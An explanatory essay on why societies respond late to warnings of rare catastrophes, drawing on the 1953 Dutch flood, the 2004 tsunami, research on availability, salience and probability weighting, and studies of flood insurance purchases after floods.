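# Why Warnings of Rare Catastrophes Are Heeded Late, and Whether Dramatising Them Helps

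## What do salience and availability mean, and when is a response slow?

A low-probability catastrophic risk is a danger that people think is unlikely in any one year but would do great harm, such as a great flood, a severe pandemic or a nuclear war. Governments and the public often respond to such dangers only after something visible has happened. Scientists, campaigners and film-makers have tried to prompt an earlier response through dramatisation, which means using a symbol, story, image or staged event to try to make a risk vivid. The best-known symbol is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close its experts think humanity is to destroying itself. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) now use many of the same methods.

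The Dutch flood of 1953 is a well-recorded case of a warning heeded only after the harm. Johan van Veen joined Rijkswaterstaat, the state agency for waterways, in 1929 and soon found that many dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands were too low for a severe storm. According to the Watersnoodmuseum's *The history of the Delta Works*, his superiors ignored his reports, and he began writing in an engineering journal as "Dr. Cassandra". In 1939 the government set up a Storm Flood Committee, with van Veen as secretary. Until then, engineers had set the height of dikes by the highest water on record. The committee instead calculated the chances of higher floods and advised planning for about 4 metres above the Dutch datum at the Hook of Holland, where the highest level measured was 3.28 metres. These figures come from the final report (1962) of the Delta Committee, which the government appointed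 after the disaster.

The money went to the war and then to reconstruction. Two days before the flood, van Veen proposed damming some of the sea-arms, though Design Museum Den Bosch's *Ominous advice regarding closing off Zeeland* describes his plan as a rough sketch, well short of a technical design. On the night of 31 January the sea rose to 3.85 metres at the Hook of Holland and broke the dikes in hundreds of places, and 1,836 people drowned. The minister appointed the Delta Committee within twenty days. Work on the first storm barrier began within a year, and the Delta Act followed five years after the flood. The engineers' case was much the same in March 1953 as in January. The committee admitted that the country had passed over such measures before because of their very high cost.

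### Salience, vividness and availability

Salience is how strongly something stands out from its surroundings and draws attention. The economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer trace it to contrast, surprise and prominence, and say that a salient thing draws attention automatically, even when people aren't looking for it. Salience depends as much on the setting as on the thing itself, so a siren is much more salient in a quiet village than in a city where one sounds every night.

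Vividness is the use of concrete wording, strong images and emotional detail to present something, as opposed to a bare statement of the same content. Availability is how easily someone can recall examples of something, and the availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely or frequent it is by that ease. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, pointed out that ease of recall usually goes along with real frequency. But other things also affect recall, so the habit leads to predictable errors.

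Vividness, salience and availability do not always go together, since a message can be vivid without making its argument easier to recall. Smith and Shaffer's *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* reports an experiment in which 45 students read one of three versions of a message about the dangers of smoking, drinking and overeating. The plain version explained that alcohol slows reactions and so makes accidents more likely. One vivid version described "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". The other described reactions slowing to a snail's pace, an image with little bearing on health. Readers rated both as more vivid than the plain version. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they wrote down every argument they could remember. The plain group recalled 4.17 arguments on average, the snail group 4.18 and the accident group 6.46. Each group had only about fifteen people, and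 they took the memory test after a few minutes, so the result has no direct bearing on how people judge risks years later.

Availability can also be a poor guide to the danger itself. Friesland and Groningen, in the north of the Netherlands, had never had a flood like that of 1953, and the Delta Committee remarked that this made the danger "less apparent" there. Yet the northern dikes also fell short of its standard. The committee used as its yardstick the level that the sea would exceed about once in 10,000 years. In the south-west, this was a little over a metre above the highest water on record. On parts of the northern coast it was about two metres above, because the worst storms of the previous 150 years had happened to miss the area. The record therefore understated the danger more there than in the south-west, and northerners who judged by memory would have felt safer than they were.

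### From attention to reduced risk

"Response" can mean anything from reading a headline to closing off an estuary. We can infer little about one kind of response from evidence about another, so it helps to set them out as a chain.

| Link | What it covers | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People notice the danger and think about it | Counts of news stories and internet searches |
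| Concern | They judge it serious, or worry about it | Survey questions on worry and perceived risk |
| Priority | They rank it above other problems | Questions that ask for the "most important problem" facing the country |
| Personal action | They do something themselves | Behaviour: insurance bought, homes protected, money given, votes cast |
| Policy | Governments commit themselves | Laws, regulations and budgets |
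| Reduction of the risk | The chance of the harm, or its size, falls | Engineering estimates, failure rates, losses over time |

*The Economics of Attention* defines attention as the selective allocation of "a scarce, rivalrous mental resource". It is rivalrous because attention given to one task is unavailable to others. Issues compete even more strictly for priority, which political scientists call issue salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the problems that voters or officials think important. A survey respondent can say she is very worried about ten different things without having to choose between them. Asking her to name the single most important problem is a stricter test of salience, and setting a budget is a stricter test than either survey question.

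Each measure has a weakness. Searches may surge because people are curious about a film or because they fear what it portrays. People misreport their own behaviour. A parliament can pass a law without funding it or providing inspectors.

In the Netherlands, officials knew which dikes were weak but gave other work priority. According to an account from the Watersnoodmuseum, the weak spots were practically marked on the map, and nobody acted on this. The reference publisher EBSCO reports that Dutch leaders ranked rebuilding after the war above the dikes, and that many residents felt no immediate concern because the dikes stood half a metre above the highest known water level.

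The links need not occur in order, either. In November 1952, before any disaster had stirred the public, the minister for waterways ordered a study of closing the larger sea-arms. Safety also came long after policy. The largest barrier, across the Oosterschelde, opened in 1986, twenty-eight years after the Delta Act.

The last link is unusually easy to measure for floods. The Delta Committee estimated that the sea had about a 1 in 300 chance each year of reaching its 1953 level. Dikes that could withstand the 1-in-10,000-year level would therefore be about thirty times safer. Most catastrophes have no such measure, so a quiet decade could mean either that the precautions worked or that the danger never came.

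### Expected loss

To say whether a danger deserved a response, one needs some way to weigh a rare large harm against a certain smaller cost. The usual tool is expected loss: the probability of the harm in a given period times its size. The mathematician van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, reported an economic loss from the 1953 flood of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders. With a yearly chance of 1 in 300, that gives

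(1/300) × 1.5 to 2 billion guilders = about 5 to 6.7 million guilders a year.

The same calculation for the 1,836 deaths gives about six a year. Both figures are too low, because they leave out smaller floods and assume that every higher flood would do only as much damage as the one in 1953. They also treat 1,836 deaths in one night as equal to six deaths a year for three centuries, which some people would reject.

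The harm matters as much as the chance. In his worked example van Dantzig took, as his highest reasonable estimates, a yearly flood probability of 0.0038 and protected property worth 10 billion guilders. The probability is close to 1 in 300, yet the expected loss comes to 38 million guilders a year. He then asked how much higher a dike should be. In the simplest version of his model, raising it by X metres leads to a total cost of

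I₀ + kX + (100/δ) · p₀ · e^(−αX) · V.

Here I₀ is the cost of starting work and k is the cost of each further metre. The last term is the present value of the expected losses from all future floods. In it, V is the value of what lies behind the dike, p₀ is the yearly chance that the sea overtops the dike at its present height, α is the rate at which that chance falls as the dike rises, and δ is the interest rate in per cent. Each extra metre costs about the same but adds less safety than the one before. The best height is where the cost of raising the dike slightly further equals the expected loss this would prevent.

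Dutch engineers worked with his approach for decades. Half a century later, CPB, the government's economic research institute, called his solution incomplete and wrong for a growing economy in *Wettelijke veiligheidsnormen tegen overstroming aan herziening toe* (2006). He had fixed the flood probability that each round of building should restore. But as a country grows richer, the same probability puts more property at risk, so CPB argued that the standard should follow the expected yearly loss instead.

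### Two meanings of "slow"

People who call a response slow may mean that it came later than the evidence justified, so that acting earlier would have been worthwhile given what was known at the time. Or they may mean that it came too late to prevent the harm. A response is often slow in both senses, but it can be slow in either one alone.

The full Delta Works would have come too late for the 1953 flood even if the government had not hesitated. The committee expected them to take 25 years, so if work had started in 1939, on the day the government appointed the Storm Flood Committee, they would have been about half finished in 1953. Raising the worst dikes would have taken less time and might have saved many people. The state also neglected the dikes along the Hollandse IJssel, which protect the low and crowded centre of the country, although Van Veen's committee had warned about them in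 particular. Those dikes held in 1953, after what the Delta Committee described as the greatest possible efforts by the engineers. If the delay was a mistake in the south-west, it was also a mistake along the Hollandse IJssel, even though the great flood never came there.

Whether a response is too late also depends on the action. In 1998, after a tsunami killed more than 1,000 people in Papua New Guinea, the Thai meteorologist Samith Dharmasaroja called for a warning system. VOA's *Thai Meteorologist Returns to Oversee Tsunami Warning System* recounts that critics accused him of scaring away tourists and that his employers eventually pushed him into retirement. The tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed more than 5,000 people in Thailand, and the prime minister then called him back to build the system. On the morning of the tsunami, it was too late to install new instruments, but there was still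 time to telephone a warning. According to Fox News, the Thai weather service told reporters that it knew about an hour beforehand that a tsunami was possible. It held back a warning because it could not tell how large the waves would be, and a false alarm could hurt tourism and anger the government.

It is harder to say whether Thailand was slow given the evidence at the time. Smith (2006), in *Extreme Waves*, notes that experts had recommended a warning system for the Indian Ocean, but VOA reports that most of the countries hit had stayed out of the existing Pacific system partly because the risk in their region seemed small. The cost was modest, at 30 million dollars for the whole ocean according to UNESCO. But nobody in 1998 could weigh that cost against the 150,000 deaths of the 2004 disaster. If officials had expected a disaster of that size only once in 500 years, that would still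 have meant 300 expected deaths a year, and a system that prevented even a small share of them would have looked cheap.

This is hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event more predictable after learning that it happened. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* describes an experiment in which Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Of those who saw only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to require precautions. Of those who also learned that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. Telling another group to guard against hindsight bias made no real difference, as 56% of them found the city negligent. So a disaster that followed a warning is, on its own, weak evidence that ignoring the warning was unreasonable. It also matters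 how many equally serious warnings came to nothing.

### Known and disputed probabilities

All this is easier with floods because they leave a record. In the century up to 1958 the sea at the Hook of Holland rose above 2.91 metres seven times, so the Delta Committee could put the chance in any winter at about one in fourteen with some confidence. There were fewer records above 3 metres, so the committee estimated the frequency of the rarest floods by extending a line through the known points, and it conceded that other lines would fit about as well. When it asked mathematicians to check the 5-metre level that it had matched to one chance in 10,000 a year, they called the figure "not entirely unacceptable", though on the low side. Even a "known" frequency is therefore partly a guess when the event is rare enough. But the dispute is about the rarest floods, and anyone can check the frequency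 of more common ones against the record.

An unprecedented catastrophe has no such curve. Nobody has lived through an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, and Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk for that reason. Familiar and striking dangers tend to worry the public more than experts, but Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that rare catastrophic ones worry experts more. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of his lecture on the subject, adds that he favours acting in advance because societies cannot learn about these risks by trial and error, as they can with many ordinary risks that are also uncertain.

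People disagree about whether an AI catastrophe should be called "low-probability". Many AI researchers do not think one improbable, while others regard the danger as negligible. Some of this disagreement arises because people have different lengths of time in mind. Someone who gives a catastrophe one chance in ten over thirty years, spread evenly, implies about 1 in 285 for each year, which is close to the Dutch estimate for the flood of 1953. The same estimate can therefore sound remote by the year and alarming over thirty years. A researcher who expects most of the danger to fall within a few years would not call the probability low even for a single year. There is no long record for AI, comparable to a century of tide readings, that could settle the disagreement.

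## Why do people ignore some rare dangers and exaggerate others?

Where the record is short, people fall back on what they can remember, and this can lead them wrong in either direction. Suppose that a town has a 1% chance of a serious flood each year, and that its residents remember the past twenty years. The chance that they have seen no flood is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82.

So in about 82% of such towns, residents have no flood to remember, and those who go by memory will conclude that there is no danger. In the other 18%, they have seen at least one flood in twenty years, which suggests a yearly chance of at least 5%, or at least five times the true figure of 1%. The estimates average 1% across many towns, even though each town's estimate is wrong.

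The same way of judging can therefore lead people to neglect a danger or exaggerate it, depending on luck. Longer memories help only gradually, since 61% of the towns would still see no flood in fifty years, and 37% would see none in a hundred. The Dutch estimate for the 1953 flood was a yearly chance of 1 in 300, and at that rate about 77% of people who live to eighty would never see one.

Years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety, and it is a mistake to treat them as proof. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk is 1% and that there is no risk at all. If the risk is 1%, the chance of twenty years without a disaster is about 0.82. After twenty such years, she should therefore still give the 1% figure a probability of 0.82 / (0.82 + 1), or 45%.

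### Judging by ease of recall

Tversky and Kahneman tested the availability heuristic on tasks unrelated to danger so that they could find the right answers by counting. They asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people said that most of them were more common in first place, and the median guess was that first place was twice as common. Offering money for accuracy made no difference. Words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place. The five letters were not typical, though, because only eight consonants are more common in third place, and someone who always answered "first" would be right about most of the others.

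In another experiment, they played people recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners asked to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 famous ones and 8.4 less famous ones. Another 99 listeners were asked whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

Those 80 people could have judged by how many names they recalled or by how easily they recalled them. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two in 1991 by asking people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate how assertive they were. Most people can find six examples quickly but struggle to find twelve. Those who listed twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who listed six, despite having recalled more evidence of assertiveness.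 In a further experiment, the researchers played music and said that it affected memory. With another explanation for their difficulty, people stopped treating it as a sign that they were unassertive.

If this carries over to dangers, a campaigner who asks the public to imagine a dozen ways a catastrophe could happen might make it seem less likely than one who asks for two. But the participants were judging their own characters, which they already knew well, and the effect may be different for a danger people have never thought about.

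Some events seem so unusual that people can recall no similar past cases. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people then try to construct a story that leads to the event. They judge the event impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind, and probable if they find one compelling story. Once people have settled on a story, they also find it harder to think of others. Tversky and Kahneman said that many readers must have thought an accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a film about one. They offered this as a familiar experience and did not test it.

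They also quoted the geographer Robert Kates, who studied how people on American flood plains made decisions and called them "very much prisoners of their experience". Residents seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from the largest recent flood. So people who have been through a flood may still be unprepared for a larger one.

### Ranking causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied the question using real dangers. They recruited 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation whose local members they considered among the best-informed people in town. Each person saw 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death, chose the more likely cause in each pair, and estimated how many times more likely it was. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

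| Pair (the likelier cause in the United States comes first) | True ratio | Students who chose correctly | League members who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke or all accidents | 1.85 | 20% | 23% |
| Suicide or homicide | 1.3 | 32% | 30% |
| Asthma or tornado | 21 | 42% | 68% |
| Lightning or botulism | 52 | 37% | 45% |
| Smallpox vaccination or smallpox | no smallpox deaths | 26% | 56% |
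| Heart disease or tornado | 8,182 | 95% | 97% |

People did better overall than the worst pairs suggest. The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%, and both groups were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other. But the smallpox vaccine killed more Americans than smallpox, which had killed none since 1949, and three-quarters of the students chose the disease. People also did not exaggerate every rare danger. Lightning killed about a hundred Americans a year and botulism about two, but most people thought botulism was the more likely cause of death.

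In a later experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate yearly deaths directly. People overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. Some of this is to be expected from anyone who is unsure, because someone who does not know that botulism kills two people a year can hardly guess much too low, but could easily do so for heart disease. However, estimates for some causes were also well above or below this general pattern. People overestimated causes such as homicide, tornadoes and floods, and underestimated causes such as asthma, diabetes and stroke.

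People were also too sure of themselves. Yudkowsky cites a follow-up in which people gave odds that their choices were correct. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. About 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide.

News coverage seemed an obvious cause of people's errors in estimating how often different causes of death occur. In the local newspaper that Lichtenstein and colleagues examined, homicide appeared 9.6 times as often as suicide, although suicide killed more people. Two of the same researchers, Combs and Slovic, then compared people's errors with the coverage in two newspapers and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. Textbooks came to present it as settled that news coverage distorts people's sense of risk.

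That conclusion has held up only in part. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched through more than 800 articles for repetitions of the 1978 American study. He found two that had measured both news coverage and people's estimates, one with 45 people in Germany and one with 85 in Switzerland. He divided the causes of death into dramatic ones, such as tornadoes and homicide, and undramatic ones, such as diabetes. Then he compared each cause's rank in the media and in people's estimates with its true rank. The media gave too much prominence to dramatic causes in all three countries, but only the American participants of the 1970s showed the same bias in their estimates. When he pooled the data, the evidence favoured the absence of such a bias in people's estimates.

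The new samples were small, and because Pachur compared ranks, he could have missed cases in which people ranked two causes correctly but badly misjudged the difference between them. Still, there is now much less support for the argument that the public must exaggerate a danger because the news covers it heavily.

After further analyses, Pachur suggested that people judge risks by deaths among those they know rather than by the news. This is sensible for many dangers. If each household has a 1% chance of a fire each year, independently of the others, someone who knows a hundred households will hear of about one fire a year and can estimate the risk fairly well. A flood, however, strikes all hundred households or none, so someone who has seen no flood in twenty years learns little from neighbours who lived through the same years. People who discount the news in favour of their own circle may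 therefore judge ordinary dangers well but miss catastrophic ones.

### Odds on paper and odds in life

So far people have been estimating how common something is. They also have to decide how much weight to give a probability that someone has told them. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992, is the best-known account of how people do this. According to the theory, people behave as though small stated probabilities were larger than they are and as though moderate and large ones were smaller. The 1992 version uses the formula

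w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight it receives in the decision. For losses they estimated γ at 0.69, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4%. Someone with these weights may pay well over the expected loss to insure against a rare disaster, even though she knows that the chance is 1% and would say so if asked.

The way people learn the odds can explain much of why they ignore some rare dangers and exaggerate others, as Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed in 2004. Some of their participants read two options with their odds, for example 3 points for certain or a 10% chance of 32 points. Others saw no odds but could press two buttons, which showed them one outcome at a time, as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted. People who read the odds chose as though they gave the rare outcome too much weight, while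 those who learned by sampling chose as though they gave it too little.

The arithmetic is similar to that of the quiet towns. Someone who presses the button for the 10% option seven times has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of never seeing the rare outcome. If she then ignores that outcome, it is because she doesn't know about it. Wulff and colleagues later pooled many experiments of this kind and confirmed that short samples account for much of the gap, though some of it remains when people have seen the rare outcome as often as its true odds imply.

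A resident of a flood plain learns about floods from both description and experience. She may have read an official map that gives her street a 1% chance of flooding each year, and she has also lived there for twenty years without a flood. The experiments tested description and experience separately, so we can't tell from them which she will rely on. If people rely more on experience, that could explain why they decline flood insurance even when, as Yudkowsky notes, it is heavily subsidised and priced far below what the risk would justify.

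Prospect theory is less definite about very rare events than its formula suggests. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 that people have trouble grasping extreme probabilities and may either ignore a highly unlikely event or overweight it, but they did not say when each would happen.

### The outcome that stands out

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer offered an answer in their salience theory of 2012. In this theory, people compare the options outcome by outcome and give extra weight to the outcome where the options differ most sharply. The theory measures the contrast between two payoffs x and y by a function such as

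|x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ),

where θ is a small positive number. Because of the sum on the bottom, the difference between 0 and 100 stands out far more than the difference between 2,400 and 2,500. The person then ranks the possible outcomes by contrast. She gives the most striking one its full probability, multiplies the next by a factor δ below 1, multiplies the one after that by δ², and so on, before rescaling the weights so that they add up to one. If δ equals 1, she simply follows the averages.

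The paper applies this to a choice that Kahneman and Tversky adapted from the economist Maurice Allais. People choose between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth 2,409 on average, but most people take the certain 2,400.

According to the theory, people take the certain sum because the gamble's 1% chance of ending up with nothing stands out. The contrast between nothing and 2,400 is almost 1, while the contrast between 2,500 and 2,400 is about 0.02. Before the rescaling, the chance of nothing lowers the gamble's relative value by 0.01 × 2,400 = 24, and the chance of the larger prize raises it by 0.33 × 100 = 33. The person multiplies the 33 by δ because the larger prize is less striking, so she takes the certain sum whenever 33δ is less than 24, or δ is below about 0.73.

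Removing the 66% chance of 2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500. The chance of getting nothing is still one percentage point higher with the 2,500 gamble, yet most people now prefer it. Both options will probably pay nothing, so the extra percentage point that settled the first choice no longer stands out and hardly affects the second. The sharpest contrast is now between winning 2,500 and winning nothing.

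In this theory, people exaggerate a rare outcome when it contrasts sharply with the alternative and neglect it when it does not. The theory is difficult to apply outside the laboratory because it is hard to know what people are comparing. A homeowner who thinks of her house under water will find the flood insurance premium trivial. If she thinks instead of the years without a flood, when she pays the premium and gets nothing for it, the premium may seem the more striking loss. Both reactions are consistent with the theory, but predicting which one she will have requires knowing how she sees the choice.

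### Neglecting the odds or the size of the loss

People judging a danger can neglect either its probability or its harm. Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard for how likely it is. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argued that strong feelings make this more likely. In one of their experiments, people said they would pay far more to avoid a 99% chance of losing a small sum of money than to avoid a 1% chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, they would pay nearly as much to avoid a 1% chance as a 99% chance.

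In another experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee offered a choice between cash and a kiss from a favourite film star. Most people chose the cash when either prize was certain, but the kiss when each had a 1% chance. The Many Labs 2 project, in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, later gave several thousand people the same choice and did not find this reversal. That result does not directly count against the shock experiment, which was about a threat and used a different measure, but it weakens the general claim that feelings make people ignore probabilities.

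Separate evidence gives that claim some support. *The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some students and 1 in 1,000,000 for others. When the cancer was described in neutral terms, students would pay more to remove the larger risk. When the death was described in gruesome detail, they would pay about the same for either. Sunstein argues that such reactions lead the public to demand too much protection, but one experiment with law students is not enough to establish this.

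Berger and colleagues give the name consequence neglect to the opposite error, in which people see that a probability is tiny and stop thinking about the harm. They expect it mainly with dangers that people have never experienced and find hard to picture. Their example is a large asteroid strike, for which the legal scholar Richard Posner used a yearly probability of between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million. If such a strike killed all eight billion people now alive, the expected loss would be

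8 billion / 100 million to 8 billion / 50 million = 80 to 160 deaths a year.

That is about as many people as lightning killed in the United States in the 1970s, and few people would say lightning poses no danger. Berger and colleagues use logic and examples to argue that consequence neglect may explain why governments were spending so little on the problem. Governments could also have spent little because they doubted that more money would reduce the risk by much.

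The same person could make both errors. She might pay a lot to remove a trace of arsenic after reading about a painful death, yet never think about asteroids because nothing has prompted her to picture one.

### Large numbers of victims

Even people who think about the harm respond weakly to its size. Yudkowsky describes a survey in which Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. People offered $80 on average to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman and others suggested that people respond to a single image, perhaps of one exhausted bird soaked in oil, which is much the same however many birds are at risk.

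The pattern also appears with human deaths. In Carson and Mitchell's work on drinking water, the stated risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, but the amount people would pay to avoid it rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If one assumes a smooth curve between those two points, each tenfold increase in risk raised the payment by about 65%.

Paul Slovic and his colleagues argue that we feel an additional death less when many people have already died, just as we notice a candle in a dark room but not in a bright one. They call this psychophysical numbing. In a 1997 study, they found that people valued saving a given number of refugees less when the camp was larger, since the same number was a smaller share of those at risk. The share also matters a good deal in other settings. In an experiment that Yudkowsky cites, people rated their support for new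 airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. Those who read that it would save 150 lives gave it an average of 10.4, and those who read that it would save 98% of 150 lives gave it 13.6, even though that is fewer lives.

These answers may partly reflect how researchers ask the question. Someone with a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" will name it regardless of the number of birds, and someone who wants to feel that she has done her part can feel that way by offering $80. Neither necessarily believes that 200,000 dead birds matter no more than 2,000. The airport result is harder to explain this way because the participants were not paying for anything.

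A related claim, that people give more to help one named child than to help victims they know only through statistics, has held up less well. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported this effect in 2007, but Maier and colleagues found no such difference when they repeated the experiment with a much larger sample. Campaigners often cite the effect when they advise focusing on a single victim of a disaster. The failed replication does not undermine the separate finding that people respond weakly to growing numbers.

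### Choosing a longer period

People tend to dismiss tiny probabilities, so it can help to state the same risk over a longer time. If the chance of dying on a single car trip is 1 in 3.5 million, someone who makes 40,000 trips in her life has about a 1.1% chance of dying in a car. If the chance of a disabling injury is 1 in 100,000 per trip, her lifetime chance of one is about 33%.

In 1978, when most American drivers did not wear seat belts, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein gave some people the risk of driving per trip and others the risk over a lifetime of driving. Those who read the lifetime figures were more inclined to say they would wear a belt, and more of them favoured a law requiring everyone to do so. The result is evidence about concern and intention rather than action, because the researchers did not record whether people later wore belts.

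The same conversion works for floods. A 1% chance of a flood each year is equivalent to a 26% chance of at least one over a thirty-year mortgage. The longer period is useful because it is close to how long people own a house. But a campaigner can make a modest risk seem urgent by choosing a long period, and an opponent can make a serious risk seem negligible by quoting it per day.

### From laboratory biases to global risks

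In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky applied these findings to catastrophes that threaten all of humanity. He took from the flood research the idea that people treat small disasters as the upper limit of what they need to prepare for, so a society used to minor hazards may take no action against major ones. He thought numbing would have a similar effect, because our determination to prevent a catastrophe does not grow tenfold when the possible death toll rises from 10 million to 100 million.

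Yudkowsky also thought that people would worry about the wrong version of a danger. In one experiment he describes, business students due to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, they offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for the flights in both directions and $7.44 for the whole trip, although the whole trip included the flights. They apparently valued cover against a specific story, an attack on an aeroplane, more than a broader policy that included it. He feared that societies would likewise pay for protection against one vivid scenario and neglect measures that would help in many.

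Human extinction could come about in many ways, so the total risk depends on the chance that at least one of them occurs. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. A forecaster who tells one detailed story about the end of the world may therefore lead people to overestimate the chance of that story while they still underestimate the total risk.

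Yudkowsky added a reason that has little to do with probability. In experiments by Latané and Darley, smoke came under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, but when three people waited together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. People look to one another to see whether there is an emergency. Yudkowsky suggested that something similar may happen with existential risks, with each person taking everyone else's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

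Several steps in this argument go well beyond what the experiments tested. The flood research concerned people who had seen small floods and ignored the possibility of large ones, but nobody has seen a small version of human extinction. The surveys on numbing covered thousands of birds or modest risks from drinking water, and we can't assume the same curve holds for billions of people. It might flatten further, or people might treat the end of humanity as a different kind of loss. Yudkowsky noticed that some people who would never hurt a child could discuss extinction calmly, and he took this as a sign that they switch to another way of thinking. He called this observation anecdotal and said there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks.

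In 2019 Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people to compare a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most people saw a greater difference between peace and the 80% catastrophe than between that catastrophe and extinction. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when asked to consider the long-term consequences. This gives some support to the idea that people do not think about what would be lost through extinction unless someone raises it. The results could also mean that people care more about those now alive than about those who might live later.

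The biggest extrapolation is from individuals to governments. The experiments tested people who answered alone, often within minutes and with nothing at stake. A state can employ engineers to calculate the risk of disasters that nobody remembers, as the Dutch did in 1939, so its plans need not share its citizens' biases. If officials ignore a danger that their own experts have quantified, faulty memory is unlikely to be the whole reason.

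We also can't tell from these biases whether the public worries too much or too little about a particular catastrophe. Availability could lead people to dismiss it because it has never happened, or to exaggerate it because they have seen it in a film. Yudkowsky himself warned against using psychology to win arguments about facts. He wrote that anyone who wants to know the odds of an asteroid strike has to study astronomy and the historical record.

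## Does living through a disaster make people prepare, and for how long?

If people judge a danger by how easily they recall examples, they should take more precautions just after a disaster and fewer as the memory fades, even if the danger stays the same. Researchers can test this over years of real decisions using insurance sales, company accounts and traffic records.

### Flood insurance in the United States

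Ordinary American home insurance excludes floods. The federal government created a separate flood insurance programme in 1968, and homeowners decide each year whether to buy a policy. The government sets the price from maps and engineering estimates and does not raise it for people whose homes have flooded. Because the price hardly changes after a flood, any rise in sales probably happens because people have become more worried.

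In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) matched yearly counts of flood insurance policies in towns across the country from 1980 to 2007 with the floods for which the president had declared a disaster. Between 1990 and 2007, such floods struck 92% of the 2,704 counties he studied, and the median county had three. For those years, he also used records of federal repair payments to identify which towns had been damaged. He compared the number of policies per person in each flooded town with the number in the year before the flood, allowing for lasting differences between towns and for anything that affected the whole state in a given year.

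Gallagher found no trend in flood insurance sales before a flood. In the year of the flood, the number of policies per person rose by 8%. It peaked a year later at 9% above its earlier level and then fell steadily, and after nine years he could no longer distinguish the difference from zero. At the peak, a town that had 100 policies before the flood would have about nine more. Another flood in the same town was followed by the same rise and fall. Costly floods had about the same effect as less costly ones, so people seem to have responded to the flood itself rather than to the amount of damage.

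*What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014) reports that recent floods raised purchases of flood insurance across 153 counties in Georgia between 1978 and 2010, but that the effect soon faded.

### Floods on television

Some local television markets in the United States are very large. The Minneapolis market stretches more than 400 miles, from the Iowa border almost to Canada. Gallagher could therefore separate people who lived near a flood from people who only saw it on the local news.

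In towns that escaped a flood but shared a television market with a flooded area, the number of flood insurance policies rose by about 3%, a third as much as in flooded towns, and the effect lasted six years. Within a market, distance from the flood made no difference. Apart from the effect of television, living near a flood had little effect except in the closest county. Stations in markets with a flood broadcast more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere, and policy sales rose more when the flood covered more of the market.

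A flood nearby can be a sign of danger at home. To test whether viewers were responding to that danger, Gallagher used fifty years of records to find which other county in the market had the flood history most like their own. Viewers responded no more strongly when that county flooded than when a less similar one did. The coverage apparently prompted people to act without helping them work out which floods were relevant to them.

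Pachur's finding that news coverage does little to distort how people rank causes of death is compatible with this, because a news story could remind someone to buy insurance without changing how common she thinks floods are.

### What a rational learner would have done

A rational homeowner would not ignore a new flood. She would add it to the record. In the standard model that Gallagher tested, her estimate of the yearly chance of a flood is

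(S + α) / (t + α + β),

where S is the number of floods in t years of records, and α and β represent what she believed before she looked at them. Suppose that her county has had eight floods in fifty years, and that she relies almost entirely on the records, so that we can leave out α and β. Her estimate is 8/50, or 16%. If there is a flood the next year, it rises to 9/51, or 17.6%. Each dry year after that lowers it by only about 2% of its value.

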